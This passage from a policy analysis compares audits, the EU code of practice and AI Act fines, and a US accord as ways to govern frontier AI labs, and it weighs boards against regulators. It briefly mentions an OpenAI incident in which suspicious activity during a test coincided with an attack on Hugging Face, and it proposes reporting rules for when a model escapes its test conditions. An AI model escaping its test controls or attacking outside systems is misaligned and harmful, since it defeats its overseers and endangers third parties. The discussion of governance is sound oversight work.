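Illinois's SB 315 uses outside audits. An outside auditor can examine files that a regulator would not see by reading the company's own summary. How much that helps a board depends on whether the auditor reports to the directors and may question the lab's rules. A lab that follows weak rules would pass an audit that only compares its conduct with its own framework.

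The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to describing a board's job. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. A board committee can oversee the risks, but the people who check the work must report to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body. The code also asks companies to give everyone in these roles enough staff, money and access to information. OpenAI's committee has no publicly known staff of its own, so it would have to explain how it meets that standard.

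Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, 3% is about $2 billion, which is large enough to get directors' attention. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

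In the United States, the White House accord of September 2026 contains the most specific commitments on boards but has the weakest enforcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but there is no legal penalty for breaking it. It could gain some force indirectly, because shareholders might sue a listed company that falsely told investors it had the promised committee and auditor.

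### Should outside regulation do the main work?

One argument for relying on regulation is that most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people with no claim against the board, whereas shareholders can recover what the company lost. Regulation can also bind every lab at once. A director who votes alone for a two-month delay has to answer the argument that a less careful rival will launch first, and that argument is much weaker if the law requires every lab to wait. Investors and staff would also be less able to reverse a cautious decision by threatening to move to a competitor, because the competitor would be under the same law.

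A serious argument for relying on boards rather than regulators is that regulators are slow and know less. Even if OpenAI's responders had treated the suspicious activity of 27 June 2026 as a critical incident that day, a report due within 15 days could have reached California as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. A director with a direct line to the responders could have asked on the afternoon of 27 June for the test to stop. Labs also change their models and methods faster than legislators can rewrite technical rules.

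But a board's speed is only an advantage if directors hear about the danger and want to act. OpenAI's committee had the power to intervene and apparently did not, and shareholders would have trouble holding anyone responsible for that. Regulation therefore has to be the main way to set minimum safeguards and penalize labs that ignore them. Regulators can't decide day to day whether a particular test is safe to run, so boards' greater speed still matters, and the most useful laws would require directors to use it.

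A law could require a board committee to approve in writing the conditions for a lab's most dangerous tests, and require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day if a model escapes those conditions. Directors could then no longer defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them what staff were testing. A regulator would have a dated record of who accepted which risk, and a shareholder could ask for it as a formal board paper. However, some good candidates would refuse to join the committee, and nervous directors might demand paperwork that made nobody safer. Limiting the law to tests in which a model could cause severe harm outside the lab would reduce both problems.
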